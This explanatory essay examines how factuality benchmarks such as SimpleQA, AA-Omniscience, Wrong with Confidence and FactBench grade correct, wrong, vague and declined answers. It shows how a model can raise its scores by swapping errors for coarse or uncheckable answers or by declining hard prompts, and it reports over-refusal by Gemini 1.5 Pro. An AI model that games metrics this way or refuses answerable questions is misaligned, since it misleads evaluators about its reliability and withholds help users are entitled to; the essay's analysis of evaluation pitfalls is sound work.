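SimpleQA's grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, and so does a reply that lacks the required detail but doesn't contradict the reference answer. If the question is when Tarrow was born, "in the 19th century" gets the same grade as "I don't know".

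OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) gives both accuracy and a hallucination rate for SimpleQA. If both are shares of all the questions, the remainder is the share that the model didn't attempt. A reader can then tell whether a model knows more or is only more cautious. Accuracy rises when a model knows more, but errors can fall with no change in accuracy when it replaces wrong answers with vague ones. Accuracy alone doesn't show how often the model was wrong, and neither figure shows how often it gave a coarse answer.

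Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, gave coarse answers a separate grade. Their test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. They told models that declining was better than answering wrongly. One question asked for the energy content of a fuel made from coal, to one decimal place. The grader would mark "24.8" correct and "25" partially correct.

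If a model has $c$ correct answers, $p$ partially correct ones, $i$ incorrect ones and $a$ abstentions, its two main scores are

$$\text{net score}=100\times\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

A coarse answer, like "I don't know", neither raises nor lowers the net score. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 60 incorrectly. Its net score is −20 and its hallucination rate is 100%. If it replaces all 60 errors with coarse answers that count as partially correct, its net score rises to 40 and its hallucination rate falls to zero, but its accuracy stays at 40%.

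The net score also treats a useful coarse answer the same as silence, even though "25" would be close enough for many purposes. It gives no credit for correct answers if the model makes an equal number of errors. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score zero and rank fourth among the 36 models they tested. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

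Models can get high scores by behaving in very different ways. The table uses results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a newer version of the test. The net scores, Claude's accuracy and Gemini's hallucination rate are published, and the other figures are calculated from the formulas. All are rounded.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Coarse or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
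|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong ones. Gemini is the better choice if an error does a lot of harm, and Claude may be better if the user will check every answer anyway. The published results don't show how Gemini's 37% divides between coarse answers and abstentions.

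Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) used the net score to call Carbon the model "least likely to hallucinate", but Artificial Analysis measured a lower hallucination rate, 4%, for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. Argon wasn't among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Its low hallucination rate therefore comes more from declining to answer than from answering correctly.

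An earlier result is an example of a gain in knowledge. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro took first place with a net score of 13, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that it was 14 percentage points more accurate than Grok 4. Grok 4's accuracy was 39%, so Gemini's was about 53%. By the formulas, each model was wrong on about 40% of the questions, so Gemini was ahead because it gave more correct answers, not because it made fewer errors.

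Scores from the two versions of the test aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on version 1.1 without having got worse.

### When the choice of denominator changes the result

An error rate can be a share of all questions or only of those the model tried to answer. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, show that these two rates can move in opposite directions. They asked five open models 142 factual questions, then repeated each question with a key piece of information missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

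When the questions were missing information, the share of all questions that the models got wrong fell from 38.5% to 34.5%. But the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the incomplete questions, and the error rate among the answers they did give rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The share of all questions that they answered correctly fell from 59.9% to 31.8%. Reporting only the first pair of figures would make the models look more accurate on the incomplete questions, which they answered correctly much less often.

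The grading of declined answers also needs checking. Two raters had both marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, so measuring their agreement couldn't reveal the problem. Sadi and colleagues found it by reviewing 468 replies with the help of an AI model, and they changed 247 of the grades. If an auditor misses a mistake like this, a model that asks sensible questions will seem to make more errors than one that guesses.

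The study also suggests caution about errors that an auditor has classified as hedged. The models did not hedge 75.3% of their wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge was a weak sign that an answer was wrong. An auditor should count the hedges on correct claims as well as on wrong ones.

### Refusals and undecidable claims in long answers

Long answers need a separate category for claims that nobody can settle. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks claims against web evidence and labels each one supported, unsupported or undecidable. It reports that its method, VERIFY, matches human judgements of factuality more closely than earlier methods do.

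The extra label helps readers detect a model that replaces errors with uncheckable claims. Suppose an old answer has 80 supported claims and 20 unsupported ones, while a new answer has 80 supported, 5 unsupported and 15 undecidable. If the scorer leaves out the undecidable claims, precision rises from 80% to 94%. If it counts them against the model, precision stays at 80%. Publishing all three counts avoids having to choose between these methods. However, an undecidable claim may be an obscure truth or an empty phrase, so someone still has to read a sample.

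Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used their method to find 1,000 prompts that often lead models into factual errors, and sorted them into easy, moderate and hard. Precision fell as the prompts got harder, so a model can raise its average by declining the hard ones. A model with 90% precision on 50 easy prompts and 60% on 50 hard ones averages 75%. If it declines half of the hard prompts and the scorer leaves them out, its average rises to 80%.

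The researchers found that Gemini 1.5 Pro refused notably more often than the other models they tested, and judged that it was over-refusing in 25% of cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, so that figure is no guide to current ones, but the remedy is still to compare two models only on the prompts that both answered and to publish the number that each declined. Neither step would catch a vague answer like B.
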